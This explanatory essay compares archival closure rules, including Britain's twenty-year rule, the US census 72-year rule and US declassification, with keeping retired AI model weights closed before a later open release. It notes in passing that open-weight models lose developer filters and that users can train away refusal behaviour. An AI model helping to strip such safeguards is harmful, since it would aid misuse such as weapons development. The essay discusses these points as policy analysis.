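# Archival closure periods, declassification schedules and the delayed release of archived AI models

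## What is a closure period, and why ask about one for AI models?

A closure period is the time during which the public may not see a preserved record. Governments apply closure periods to cabinet papers, census returns, diplomatic correspondence and intelligence files. When the period ends, anyone may normally read the record. The period is 20 years for most British government files, 25 for most classified US records of lasting value, and 72 for individual US census answers. Nuclear weapons data has no set term. AI companies now hold something comparable, the stored files of models they have withdrawn from service. Archival rules offer a way to think about whether those files could also stay closed for a time and then open.

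The 1950 US census records went through a full closure period. That spring, 140,000 enumerators counted 151 million people and asked everyone twenty questions. For the next 72 years, according to the National Archives' *1950 Census Fact Sheet*, only the person named on a form or that person's legal heir could obtain it. At one minute past midnight on 1 April 2022, the archive put 6.4 million scanned pages online for anyone to search or download in bulk. In that day's press release (US National Archives, 2022), the head of the agency, David Ferriero, said he looked forward to finding his family in Beverly, Massachusetts, in the first census to include him. The 72-year rule had already set the release date, so nobody had to argue in 2022 for opening the records.

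### Preserving, closing, declassifying, publishing

Preserving, closing, declassifying and publishing a record are separate decisions, though people often confuse them. Different officials may make them, years apart, and one decision does not settle the others.

Preservation comes before everything else, because a record that nobody keeps has no closure period to run. Most government paper never gets that far. When Britain planned its move to a twenty-year rule, officials expected to bring forward the review of 3.3 million records and to select only a small proportion for permanent keeping, according to The National Archives' *'20-year rule' frequently asked questions*. (This is the British archive, at Kew in London, which shares its name with the American one.)

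Closing a record means keeping it but denying the public access. Closure is separate from custody. A British department may get permission to keep a file for more than twenty years, but The National Archives' *Retention* (2016) says this permission concerns "who holds the information, not access". Members of the public can still request the file from the department under the Freedom of Information Act. They can also request a closed file already held at The National Archives, and officials must then review it again.

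Declassification removes a formal secrecy status, which most people's records never had. US census forms, for example, were never classified, yet they stayed closed for 72 years. A document can also lose its secrecy status and stay closed. US federal access regulations, published online in the eCFR, require archivists to screen some unclassified records for other information that the law exempts from release. British files may arrive at the National Archives in Kew with their old protective markings still on the cover, but those markings no longer have any force, and only the closure decision determines access.

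Publication can give the public more or less access to a record. The whole census went online. When the Cabinet Office opened more than 600 files, mostly from Tony Blair's government in 2004 and 2005, the archive digitised just over 80 of them, according to The National Archives' *More than 600 government files released under 20-year rule*. People have to order the rest and read them at Kew. A file can also open on schedule with pages missing. STV News' *Cover-up claim as Andrew file withheld from the National Archives* describes a Downing Street file on royal visits from the same years. Journalists with early access saw minutes of a meeting about the travel plans of several royals, including the then Duke of York. Officials removed the minutes before the public got the file, and the Cabinet Office blamed an administrative error.

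### What every closure rule has to settle

The British "twenty-year rule" is two rules. One requires departments to transfer records to the archive, and the other requires public bodies to release most of them. The American rules are different, but any closure rule has to specify when the closure period starts, how long it lasts, who may extend it and what happens if nobody acts.

The date from which a closure period is counted can add years to the wait. For the census, the period starts on census day. Under The National Archives' *Principles for determining the access status of records on transfer* (2016), British archivists count from the end date of the file, not the date of each paper in it. With a 20-year closure period, a letter from 1998 in a file whose last paper dates from 2005 therefore stays closed until 2025.

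Some rules set a fixed term of closure, and others set a ceiling date, the latest date to which closure may run unless somebody approves a named exemption. The date, event or review outcome that ends a closure is its trigger. The main American rule for secrets, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), sets a ceiling. When officials classify information, they must choose a specific date or event that will end its secrecy. If they cannot settle on an earlier trigger, the term is ten years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough to require it. The order was still the governing policy in December 2025, when the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) summarised it for Congress. British departments have more flexibility. If they cannot name an opening date, they may name a review date, usually ten years off. They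 must justify any closure beyond a century with particular care, and the archive refuses requests for permanent closure.

A government body that wants to keep records closed for longer normally has to persuade someone else, but a company that holds its own old AI models does not. A British department applies through the archive to an advisory council, and a Secretary of State then decides. An American agency that wants to keep a record classified past 25 years has to show that it fits one of nine exemptions and satisfy an interagency Appeals Panel. The closure period for the American census is set by an agreement between two agencies, which must both consent to any change and publish it in the government's official journal (National Archives, 2022).

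The default when nobody acts arguably matters more than the number of years. In the United States, classified records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified on 31 December of the year in which they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them, according to the text the White House sent to the press in January 2010. In Britain, a file moves only after staff have selected it, checked it for sensitive material and prepared it for transfer. If they fall behind, the file stays where it is and the department must ask permission to keep the backlog. So, at least on paper, inaction tends to end secrecy in the United States but prolong closure in Britain. Even a declassified American record may still be waiting for an archivist to screen it.

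### What closure protects

Most British government files contain no military secrets, and the worry about opening them early is that it could make government work less well. In the UK government's *Government response to the 30-year rule Review*, ministers defended a twenty-year term as a better balance between openness, cost and the protection of information that "could harm good government" if it came out too soon. The usual concern is that civil servants will write blander memos, or none, if they expect to see them in the newspapers while still in post. After twenty years, most of the people involved will have left their posts.

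The closure period for census records protects personal privacy. The U.S. Census Bureau describes 72 years as a balance between the public's claim on federal records and the need for confidentiality. Privacy becomes less of a concern over that time because many of the adults on the forms die before the records open. British archivists apply this reasoning more directly and treat the individual's lifetime as the right closure period for personal data.

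Classification protects national security and foreign relations. The American order limits it to a list of subjects that includes military plans, intelligence sources and methods, cryptology, dealings with foreign governments, weak points in infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. An AI company has an obvious commercial reason to keep its old models to itself, but that reason would not justify classification under the order.

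All these rules rest on the assumption that sensitivity declines with time, and British archivists give this as their reason for insisting on a finite term. The American order exempts information from its ordinary time limits if it would clearly reveal a human intelligence source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Nuclear weapons information is covered separately by the Atomic Energy Act and labeled Restricted Data. It is never declassified by the passage of time alone, and the declassification rules in the eCFR require agencies to certify, when their records enter the archive, that they have reviewed them for Restricted Data.

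| Records | Closure period | Clock starts | Main interest protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government files | 20 years for most | End date of the file | Officials' candour and good government |
| US census answers | 72 years | Census day | Personal privacy |
| Classified US records of lasting value | 25 years, unless exempt | Date the record originated | National security and foreign relations |
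| US Restricted Data | No set period | No clock | Control of nuclear weapons information |

### Weights, and what it means to retire a model

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, with many connections between them. Each connection has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. During training, software adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, until the network does its job well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a very large file of weights, which costs almost nothing to copy. Anyone who has the file, the model's code and enough computing power can run the model.

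Most people who use a leading model never touch that file. They send requests to the company's computers through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software connect to the model, and get answers back. The company can filter what goes in and out, watch for abuse and cut off a customer. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone may download, run and modify the model on their own machines. The download does not include the developer's filters. The model itself still tends to refuse dangerous requests, but users can remove that behavior with some further training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how governments and developers handle such models, stresses that nobody can recall weights after release.

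Companies retire models quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls a model retired when it is no longer available and requests to it fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 15 June 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025. OpenAI calls this a "shutdown" and has scheduled GPT-5, a model from August 2025, for removal from its API on 11 December 2026. Retirement does not always end all access. Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers.

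Retired AI models need not be deleted. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. In archival terms, Claude Opus 4 is therefore a preserved but closed record. Declassification has no real equivalent here, because no government classified the model. Publishing it would mean releasing its weights openly. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", but gives no date or condition that would trigger this. The closure is also partly a side effect, because Anthropic retires models to save the money and computing capacity needed to serve each additional one, whereas a ministry closes a file because of what it contains.

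Researchers have good reasons to want retired models back. Anthropic lists the loss of access for ongoing and comparative studies among the downsides of retirement. For example, testing whether a newer model deceives its users more often than an older one requires access to both. Access to the weights would allow more research than a restored service, because researchers could examine the network's internal workings as well as its answers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts outside scrutiny and safety research among the main benefits of open weights.

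Claude Opus 4 also illustrates the case for caution. Anthropic launched it under stricter protections than any of its earlier models, to stop people from using it to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Separate programs monitor requests and answers and block a narrow class of dangerous material, and more than 100 security controls protect the weights. Anthropic explained at the time that whoever obtains the weights can use the model without those protections, so an open-weight release would let anyone do so. Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model was dangerous enough to need these measures, and adopted them as a precaution. This uncertainty is weaker evidence than a demonstrated danger, but it is still a reason not to publish the weights the day after the model is retired.

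A later opening is worth considering because other developers catch up quickly. Advanced models that anyone can download tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Claude Opus 4 was in service for about thirteen months. If the usual lag held, models of roughly its general ability were already free to download by the time it retired. It is harder to judge whether they matched it on the particular skills that worried Anthropic, and a lag in general ability can't establish that. The quantity to estimate is the marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with material available elsewhere.

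The question is whether a developer could keep archived weights closed while releasing them would add seriously to what an attacker can do, and open them once it no longer would. Archivists can often set a closure period in years, because people die and ministers leave office on a fairly predictable timetable. For a model, the timing depends on what other developers release, which no one sets in advance.

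## Why did Britain shorten its closure period from thirty years to twenty?

Britain shortened the period to twenty years because the Freedom of Information Act had made thirty look odd. Since January 2005 the Act has let anyone request government papers as recent as last month's, yet 25-year-old papers still routinely went unpublished. An independent panel proposed fifteen years. Ministers chose twenty, largely because many civil servants are still in post fifteen years after writing a memo. Parliament changed the law in 2010 and departments began to apply it in 2013, but some have still not caught up.

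### Fifty years, then thirty

Before 1959, no law required British departments to hand over their papers or let the public read them. The National Archives' *History of the Public Records Acts* traces the modern system to a committee under Sir James Grigg, a former head of the War Office's civil service. In 1954 the committee proposed that departments transfer records by the time they were 30 years old, and that the records open to the public at 50. The Public Records Act 1958 then gave the public its first general right of access, after 50 years, so a file could spend two decades in the archive before anyone outside government had a right to read it.

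Harold Wilson's government cut the access period to thirty years in an Act of 1967, which took effect on 1 January 1968. Records were now transferred to the archive and opened at the same age, which is probably why people came to speak of a single "thirty-year rule". The archive opened most records of the Second World War together at the start of 1972, even though papers from 1945 were only 26 or 27 years old. Because of the shorter period, departments had to look harder for sensitive papers and relied more on the Lord Chancellor, the minister then responsible for the archive, to keep those papers closed for longer.

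In 2005, the Freedom of Information Act replaced this system's rules on public access. From then on, officials could refuse a request for a record, whatever its age, only if an exemption in the Act applied. But several of the exemptions lasted for thirty years, and departments still had thirty years to transfer their files.

agendaNi's *From 30 to 20 years* recounts that Gordon Brown, then prime minister, called it "an irony" that people could get information about current decisions on request while the government withheld papers on similar decisions from 20 or 25 years before. He was slightly overstating the contrast, because people could request the older papers too. But those papers were not yet routinely released, so people had to know what to ask for.

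### The Dacre review

In October 2007 Brown asked Paul Dacre, editor of the *Daily Mail*, to review the rule with the historian David Cannadine and Sir Joseph Pilling, a former head of the Northern Ireland Office's civil service. They took evidence from January to April 2008 (30 Year Rule Review, *An independent review of the '30 year rule'*) and published their report on 29 January 2009. They recommended a closure period of fifteen years (Ministry of Justice, *Big reduction in '30 year rule' recommended by independent review team*, 2009). It would apply to existing documents as well as future ones and would be phased in over fifteen years.

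The panel called the thirty-year rule "anachronistic and unsustainable". In his foreword, quoted in the Press Gazette article *Paul Dacre*, Dacre argued that secrecy had fed public cynicism and that Britain now had one of the world's less liberal access regimes. Maurice Frankel of the Campaign for Freedom of Information, a pressure group, argued that after fifteen years the ministers involved would probably still be around to answer questions about what they had done.

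Not every historian wanted the change. agendaNi reported that Anthony Seldon thought a shorter period would cause more problems than it solved and might make government worse. He also doubted that historians would gain much, because interviews usually reveal the outline of events long before the files open. He has a point about the outline, but interviews alone can't show whether people remembered events correctly.

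### Would officials stop writing things down?

The main objection was that a shorter period might make officials less candid. According to Panopticon's *Proposal to Halve Thirty Year Rule*, a post on an information-law blog, both serving and retired civil servants told the panel they worried about a "chilling effect". The panel nonetheless concluded that most had come to terms with freedom of information. Some said the prospect of early scrutiny led to better-argued papers and fuller records.

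The panel accepted part of this worry, agreeing that as demand for early disclosure grows, "the detail and accuracy of that documentation can correspondingly diminish". It therefore suggested an explicit duty in the Civil Service Code to keep full, accurate and impartial records, and recommended removing civil servants' names from released papers where possible. Meanwhile, government lawyers had been arguing in several tribunal cases that disclosure would have the same chilling effect that the panel thought most officials no longer felt.

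Freedom of information offers a partial test of this argument, because it can expose a paper years before its closure period ends. In January 2016, eleven years after the Act took effect, Christopher Graham, then the Information Commissioner, told the government-appointed Independent Commission on Freedom of Information that he saw no evidence of harm to the frankness of advice to ministers (*Oral Evidence Session 20 January 2016 transcript*, 2016). Graham recalled Lord O'Donnell complaining, as head of the civil service, that he never knew whom he was writing cabinet minutes for, which Graham thought "rather dramatic".

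I would not put much weight on either man's testimony — one enforced the Act and the other had to live with it.

The harm would be hard to detect even if it were real, because a memo that nobody wrote leaves no record. Still, if the risk of disclosure within months has not visibly damaged advice, release after fifteen or twenty years seems unlikely to. But Graham tied his view to the exemptions in the Act, one of which lets officials withhold policy advice while it is recent. His evidence therefore supports a long closure period with protection in the meantime better than it supports a very short one.

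### Why twenty and not fifteen

Brown announced in June 2009 that the government preferred twenty years, and ministers explained the choice in February 2010. The panel had conceded that neither fifteen nor twenty years was "beyond argument", which gave ministers room to choose between them.

The UK government's central reason for not shortening the period further was the length of careers. It observed that ministers rarely last more than fifteen years in office, but civil servants very often do. An official might have to defend a decision from early in their career while doing a different job, and ministers might find themselves "re-fighting old battles". A twenty-year period reduces this overlap but doesn't end it, since a graduate who joins the civil service at 22 is only 42 when their first memos are released. The careers argument alone would favour keeping thirty years, so the choice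 of twenty depended on how much ministers valued earlier access.

Ministers gave a second reason, unrelated to secrecy. Staff have to decide which files to keep permanently, and the importance of an event may become clear only long afterwards. Ministers thought twenty years was long enough for reviewers to judge that importance, but short enough that the events still mattered to people who had lived through them.

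Cost also influenced the decision. A news report from January 2009, preserved by News Sniffer, put the likely cost of the panel's plan at about £75 million over fifteen years. For the twenty-year rule, ministers estimated £28 million for central government over the first five years. By 2012 The National Archives expected the first transition to cost between £34.7 million and £38.5 million, excluding local authorities. BBC News' *Move to 20-year rule for secret papers will cost £52m* (2012) gave the Ministry of Justice's figure as up to £52 million. These estimates cover different periods and bodies, so the difference between them is not the cost of releasing records five years earlier. The panel had asked for additional money for the work, but ministers refused and told departments to pay for it from their existing budgets.

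Ministers accepted the panel's advice to apply the new twenty-year period to existing records. They considered this fair because people could already request those records under freedom of information law. An official who wrote a memo in 1990 expecting it to stay closed for thirty years could therefore see it released after 26.

They also agreed not to open some categories of record sooner than others. Historians would see related papers together, and staff would not have to search ten years of files for the subjects to be opened early. The same rule would save much less work with archived AI weights, because a developer has only a handful of retired models and each needs its own assessment anyway.

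### How the transition worked

The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* replaced "thirty years" with "20 years" in the law on transfers and allowed ten years for the change. The transition began on 1 January 2013, according to The National Archives' *20-year rule comes into force* (2013). Departments were to process two years of records in each calendar year. One of these was the new year of files due, and the other reduced the backlog by a year, so getting from thirty to twenty took ten years.

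Take a file from 1990. Under the old rule, the department had until the end of 2020 to transfer it, and the exemptions that lasted thirty years would also have lapsed then. The public could have expected to read it at the start of 2021. The timetable from The National Archives instead put both deadlines at the end of 2016, four years sooner. Later files gained more:

| Year of record | Old deadline (end of year) | New deadline (end of year) | Years gained |
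|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 2014 | 2013 | 1 |
| 1990 | 2020 | 2016 | 4 |
| 1996 | 2026 | 2019 | 7 |
| 2000 | 2030 | 2021 | 9 |
| 2002 | 2032 | 2022 | 10 |

The archive expected its annual intake to double to 90,000 records, which would need ten extra kilometres of shelving over the transition.

Local archives had a later timetable. About 116 local authority archives hold public records of mainly local interest, from bodies such as magistrates' courts, hospitals and prisons. Ministers feared that starting these archives in 2013 would cost more than it was worth, so they planned a second ten-year transition from 2015, subject to a study of its costs. Consistent with that plan, government funding to help local archives with the work ended in 2025, according to The National Archives' *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026).

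### What opens at twenty years, and what does not

A file that reaches the archive on time may still be closed. Sir Alex Allan, a former senior civil servant, reviewed the system for the government in 2014. His *Records Review* distinguishes three outcomes for a record worth keeping: the department may retain it, transfer it closed or transfer it open. In the release of 1983 and 1984 files that agendaNi covered, 1,047 files (slightly under two-thirds) opened without cuts, 366 opened in part and 225 stayed closed.

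Under the 2010 Act, some exemptions last longer than others. After twenty years, officials can no longer rely on the exemptions for policy formulation, legal advice, court records, audits or investigations by public authorities. The policy formulation exemption matters most here because it covers the frank advice that the candour argument is about.

A few exemptions kept the thirty-year period, covering commercial interests, relations between the governments within the United Kingdom, and some information about the conduct of public affairs in Northern Ireland. Ministers justified keeping it for commercial interests by pointing to infrastructure contracts that run for more than twenty years. After thirty years, a company's commercial interests can no longer keep a British public record closed.

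Other exemptions continue past both dates, including those for international relations and for the safety or health of individuals. A requester quoted in The National Archives' *Closed records relating to RFA Sir Galahad & Sir Tristram* asked why witness statements about two ships from the 1982 Falklands War would stay closed until 2065, 83 years after the war.

Royal communications got longer protection, even though the general closure period was shortened. Their exemption from disclosure used to lapse after thirty years. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, it now lasts until the record is twenty years old or until five years after the royal person's death, whichever comes later. Elizabeth II died in September 2022, so officials may withhold a letter she sent to a minister in 1990 until September 2027, when it will be about 37 years old. Officials need not weigh the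 public interest in releasing communications with the monarch, the heir or the second in line.

Ministers defended this protection for royal communications by citing the monarch's political neutrality and right to counsel, encourage and warn the government in private. The heir needs similar confidentiality while preparing for the role. The careers argument helps explain why the closure period is linked to the royal's death, since a monarch normally reigns until death and twenty years may cover only part of a reign. It explains less well why relatives who will probably never reign receive a weaker form of the protection.

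### Keeping files back

Section 3(4) of the 1958 Act lets departments keep a record past twenty years if they need it for "an administrative purpose or other special reason", in the words of the explanatory notes to the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*. Departments usually ask for one to five more years. The Advisory Council on National Records and Archives, chaired by a senior judge, examines the applications. DBS's *Records management policy* warns Ministry of Defence staff that keeping old records without approval breaches the 1958 Act.

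The Advisory Council on National Records and Archives considered 1,132 applications to retain records in the year to March 2026. It queried 306 of them, and departments withdrew nine after its challenge. Its *22nd Annual Report 2024-25* lists 1,076 applications for 2024–25, 670 for 2023–24 and 1,315 for 2022–23, so the total has fluctuated more than it has risen. Applications to transfer records with some or all of their contents closed have risen more clearly, from 2,038 in 2021–22 to 4,230 in 2025–26. That could reflect greater caution or more records coming up for transfer. The number of applications is also an unreliable measure of how many files are involved.

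When officials propose to refuse a request for a closed file, a panel drawn from the Council often reviews the refusal. These panels seldom change the result. In 2024–25 they considered 740 cases and challenged 68. Three files opened in full as a result and four in part, less than 1% of the cases considered. This may be because most of the refusals were sound.

Security and intelligence files can escape the Council's scrutiny entirely, because a standing approval from 2011 lets departments identify and keep them without applying. One file from the prime minister's office, PREM 19/3263, had already gone to Kew when the Cabinet Office asked for it back in October 2017. Officials told The National Archives that they were keeping it in October 2025, exactly eight years later. (The withdrawal of nuclear files from Kew in 2018 is a better-known case of records going back.)

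### Late files

The National Archives' *Information Management Report* separates overdue records with an approved retention from those without, and only the latter put a department in breach of the law. The Ministry of Defence has finished reviewing its records from 2003 but is still working through an older backlog, and it expects that staff may find more (MOD, 2024).

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) is in greater difficulty. In May 2025 its records staff told the Advisory Council that they risked failing to meet their legal duties, and the Council was still concerned a year later. The FCDO's priority files from 1996 should have reached the archive by the end of 2019, but in its published timetable the department expected to have them ready only in 2026, which would have been the deadline under the old thirty-year rule. Some files from 1995, including those on Africa,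 South Asia and nuclear non-proliferation, were also due to be ready in 2026, a year later than the old rule allowed. Once the files are ready, the archive needs more time to prepare them for readers.

The department blames the delay on the volume of files and the work of releasing other collections outside its normal series. It expects to finish reviewing its priority files up to 2002 by the end of 2029. Staff will start on the lower-priority files, which go back to 1983, only after that. The oldest will then be 46 years old, four years short of the fifty-year closure period that Parliament set in 1958.

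## Why are US census answers closed for 72 years?

The 72-year rule rests on two letters from 1952 whose writers gave no reason for the number, and nobody has found another document that explains it. Most likely, they copied a 72-year gap that had arisen by chance ten years earlier. The US National Archives later defended the rule as protecting adults for the rest of their lives. It does that fairly well, but it protects people counted as children much less.

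### An agreement about microfilm

In August 1952 Roy Peel, director of the Census Bureau, wrote to Wayne Grover, the Archivist of the United States, offering to hand over the original census forms and microfilm copies as his staff finished with them. Most of the letter is about film, and three of its four conditions deal with matters such as keeping the negatives and positive copies in different cities. The fourth allowed the archive to disclose information 72 years after a census for "legitimate historical, genealogical or other worth-while research", provided that nobody used it to harm the people recorded. Grover accepted in October. The National Archives' *1952 Exchange of Correspondence* (1952) includes the conditions in full.

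The two men had agreed to narrower access than today's rule allows. Grover listed what would make a request legitimate, including the searcher's reputation as a researcher, a post at an established institution or a connection with the family concerned. The letters do not mention letting the general public copy a whole census, which the archive allowed in 2022.

The 72-year closure for census answers was longer than usual. Under a 1950 law, restrictions on most federal records lapsed after 50 years unless the Archivist of the United States decided otherwise. According to the National Archives, Wayne Grover, who then held that post, had told Congress that census returns might need to stay closed for longer, though not forever.

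### Is 72 years a lifetime?

When Jessie Kratz, the historian of the National Archives, started work there, she heard that 72 years was a lifespan. NPR's *The U.S. census's 72-year confidentiality rule has a strange history* (2022) compared this explanation with life expectancy figures. Average life expectancy was 68 when Peel wrote his letter and about 73 when Congress gave the agreement legal force in 1978, so 72 matches neither figure. In 1973, James Rhoads, then the Archivist, told Congress that the files contained no evidence of why anyone had chosen 72 years.

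Kratz guesses that officials were following a precedent. In 1942 the Census Bureau transferred the returns for 1790 to 1870 to the archive, which opened them. The newest were then 72 years old. When Peel and Grover made their agreement ten years later, the 1880 returns had just reached the same age, and the archive opened those too. James O'Neill, then acting Archivist, gave Congress the same account in 1975, but Kratz told NPR that she had never seen a document confirming it.

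If she is right, the 72 years between 1870 and 1942 were just the time it took for the books to reach the archive. The precedent would then have had little to do with privacy, because officials in 1942 did not regard returns that old as confidential. Until 1840, census law had required marshals to post the returns in two public places so that people could correct mistakes. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Confidentiality and Privacy*, the public could freely consult the volumes for 1790 to 1880 until 1904, when the bureau stopped this because so much handling had damaged them.

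Life expectancy at birth would be a poor guide anyway, because a census counts people of every age and the relevant figure is how many years they have left. The table shows how old people would be when their records open under the closure periods of the United States and three other countries.

| Age on census day | United States (72 years) | Canada (92 years) | Australia (99 years) | Britain (100 years) |
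|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 72 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| 10 | 82 | 102 | 109 | 110 |
| 20 | 92 | 112 | 119 | 120 |
| 30 | 102 | 122 | 129 | 130 |

An infant counted in the 1950 census was about 72 when the returns opened, and many of the people named were still alive, probably tens of millions of them. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Age Search Service on Pause* told family historians that many would find themselves in the records for the first time. The 1960 returns are due to open on 1 April 2032.

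O'Neill defended the 72-year closure by arguing that the government promises confidentiality to adults, "to protect them throughout their adult lives". Someone who answered the census at 21 would be 93 when the record opened. People counted as children are younger when their records open, although a census form usually reveals less about an infant than about a parent, whose job or income it may record.

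### Longer closures elsewhere

Britain, Canada and Australia all keep census returns closed for longer than 72 years. Britain closes them for 100 years, which is longer than almost everyone lives. The 1921 returns for England and Wales opened in January 2022, three months before the American returns for 1950. The 1911 returns opened early, in 2009, after a freedom of information challenge, but archivists masked the column on people's infirmities until 2012 so that the most sensitive answers stayed closed for the full term. Canada closes its returns for 92 years, so some people counted as infants are still alive when their returns open. Its 1931 returns opened in June 2023.

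Australia requires consent as well as a closure period. For most of the twentieth century it destroyed the named forms from its national censuses. Since 2001 it has kept the forms of people who agree, and the first will open in 2100. Canada also asked for consent in 2006, 2011 and 2016, then dropped the requirement. Asking for consent respects the individual better than any fixed period, but historians lose the records of everyone who refused or skipped the question, and those people may well differ from those who agreed.

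The four periods differ by up to 28 years, but all are estimates of how long the people on the forms will live, not of how useful the information is. A list of who lived in a street in 1950, and what they did for a living, was at least as valuable to a historian in 2022 as it had been in 1951. It became safer to publish because most of the adults on it had died. A closure period based on lifespans would suit an AI model only to the extent that the model had memorised personal data, because its ability to help someone build a weapon does not decline as people die.

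### The attempt to close the returns for good

The first challenge to the 72-year rule came in 1972, shortly before the archive was to open the 1900 returns. The Census Bureau argued that the agreement behind the rule was invalid because it conflicted with the law on census confidentiality. That law set no end date, and the bureau took it to mean that the returns should stay closed forever. The Justice Department sided with the archive in June 1973, and the returns opened later that year.

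At a U.S. Senate hearing published as *The Availability of Census Records* (1976), Vincent Barabba, then director of the Census Bureau, called the 1952 agreement "a mistake" that his agency could not revoke on its own. Presidents had promised since 1910 that nobody would disclose individual answers. Barabba feared that people would be less willing to answer if the government qualified that promise, and that even a small drop in cooperation would damage the figures used to allot seats in Congress. He admitted he did not know whether this would happen, but he thought the government should be certain before taking the risk.

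O'Neill replied that people worried about tax inspectors and investigators seeing their answers now, not about historians seeing them in 75 years. He had no survey to prove this, but the distinction is sensible. In a 2018 survey that OPB (2025) cites, 28% of people were very or extremely concerned that the bureau would not keep their 2020 answers confidential, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they had the distant release in mind. Barabba's argument from past promises was also weak for the disputed 1900 census returns, because the first presidential promise came ten years after that census.

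O'Neill testified that he knew of no complaint about opening the 1900 returns, but Barabba read out a letter from someone whose family was recorded as white in 1820, then as mulatto, and as black in 1900. The writer wanted the bureau to change the entries before the public saw them, to spare living relatives embarrassment. A closure period based on the lifetimes of the people counted does not protect their descendants from such embarrassment, and one that did would have no obvious end.

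Senators considered two bills. One would have opened the returns to approved researchers after 50 years, and to medical researchers after ten. The other, which the House had passed, would have opened them to historians and genealogists after 75 years. Congress adopted neither period. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-416* (1978) instead requires the archive to follow the 1952 correspondence and any later amendments to it, so the number 72 does not appear in the Act. The Act also cut the general limit on restricting other agencies' records from 50 years to 30.

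Meanwhile the archive had opened the 1900 returns in stages. At first only approved historical, legal and genealogical researchers could read them, at the archive and with almost no copying. By May 1976 they could order copies of pages by post. Barabba objected that each page listed about 50 people, so a request about one family exposed up to ten others. In 1977 the archive lifted all restrictions and let libraries and research institutions buy whole rolls of film.

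Relaxing the rules took about four years. Officials told the Senate that freedom of information law gave them no apparent basis for refusing copies to approved researchers, and that people who could not travel had complained. These reasons had little to do with any new judgement of the danger. O'Neill had also conceded that the archive would lose effective control of access once copies left its buildings.

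### Using the answers while they are closed

Between 1935 and 1976 the bureau helped almost ten million people obtain entries from closed returns, mostly because they wanted proof of age for a pension. In January 2026 it revised the rules for such requests and removed two sections, including one on "detrimental use of information". The Census Project's *Rule Change on Furnishing Personal Census Data* (2026) quotes the bureau's explanation that the removed sections merely restated the statute.

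Researchers who want to study thousands of people can apply to work in a federal research data centre. This is restricted access, in which vetted people use closed material under supervision and the holder keeps every copy. The bureau began with business records in 1994 and had seven centres by 2002. The network has since grown and now holds answers from population censuses too.

An applicant first proposes a project and explains why published figures aren't enough. Approval usually takes 12 to 24 weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data*, and longer if a state or local government must also agree. The researcher then takes an oath of confidentiality, with criminal penalties for breaking it, and analyses the records on the bureau's systems. Staff check the results before releasing them to make sure nobody could identify an individual.

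An economist can use the centres to study how incomes changed across a generation, but somebody tracing a grandmother cannot use them, because the law allows only statistical uses. In 1976 Barabba had hoped that special tabulations and anonymous files would also satisfy most historians. O'Neill answered that researchers keep asking questions nobody foresaw when the census was taken, and that a government monopoly on the analysis was unlikely to serve the public.

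Checking results one at a time may not be enough, because someone can combine many harmless-looking tables. The Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports tests in which commercial data made it possible to reidentify more than 52 million people from the 2010 census, whose returns are not due to open until 2082. The bureau's main defence has been noise infusion, which adds small deliberate errors to published figures, but the Commerce Department restricted its use in 2026.

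### When the law changed in wartime

A promise to keep census answers confidential is reliable only while the law supports it. In 1910 President William Howard Taft proclaimed that the census had nothing to do with "army or jury service". Seven years later the bureau was giving names and ages from that census to officials enforcing the military draft. Government lawyers approved, because the 1910 law left such disclosures to the census director's discretion. Congress removed most of that discretion in 1929, when it limited individual returns to statistical use and allowed only sworn census staff to see them.

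The 1929 law held for thirteen years. In 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence agencies proposed opening individual returns to investigators, but dropped the plan after the census director, William Lane Austin, opposed it. The government forced Austin to retire in early 1941. His successor, J.C. Capt, began pressing for a similar change within days of taking office, according to the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer (in *Discussion*). After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Capt, by then the leading advocate of opening the returns, arranged for an amendment to a war powers bill that would allow it.

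The *Second War Powers Act* (1942) let the Secretary of Commerce give census records to any government agency that requested them in writing for the conduct of the war, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The Census Bureau was already helping the army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast and intern them. A census statistician went to California and used a duplicate set of punch cards to count how many lived in each area, in some cases down to the city block. The counts contained no names, so the protection for individual returns did little to prevent their use.

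The bureau also handed over names. On 4 August 1943 the Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Scientific American's *Confirmed* recounts that the Secret Service, part of his department, had them within seven days. The Daily Herald puts the number of people at 79. Seltzer thought the speed suggested that officials had done this before, although the surviving records show no similar release of Japanese Americans' names elsewhere.

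The disclosure was legal but stayed hidden for more than sixty years. The bureau had no record of it, and Anderson and Seltzer found the memos in the Commerce Department's files only in the 2000s. Kenneth Prewitt, who had apologised as director in 2000 for the bureau's part in the internment, found the new evidence convincing.

Congress restored the confidentiality of census returns in 1947, five years before Peel and Grover agreed on the 72-year closure. The public first saw the 1940 returns in April 2012, almost 69 years after the Secret Service received names from those returns.

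## How does automatic declassification at 25 years work in the United States?

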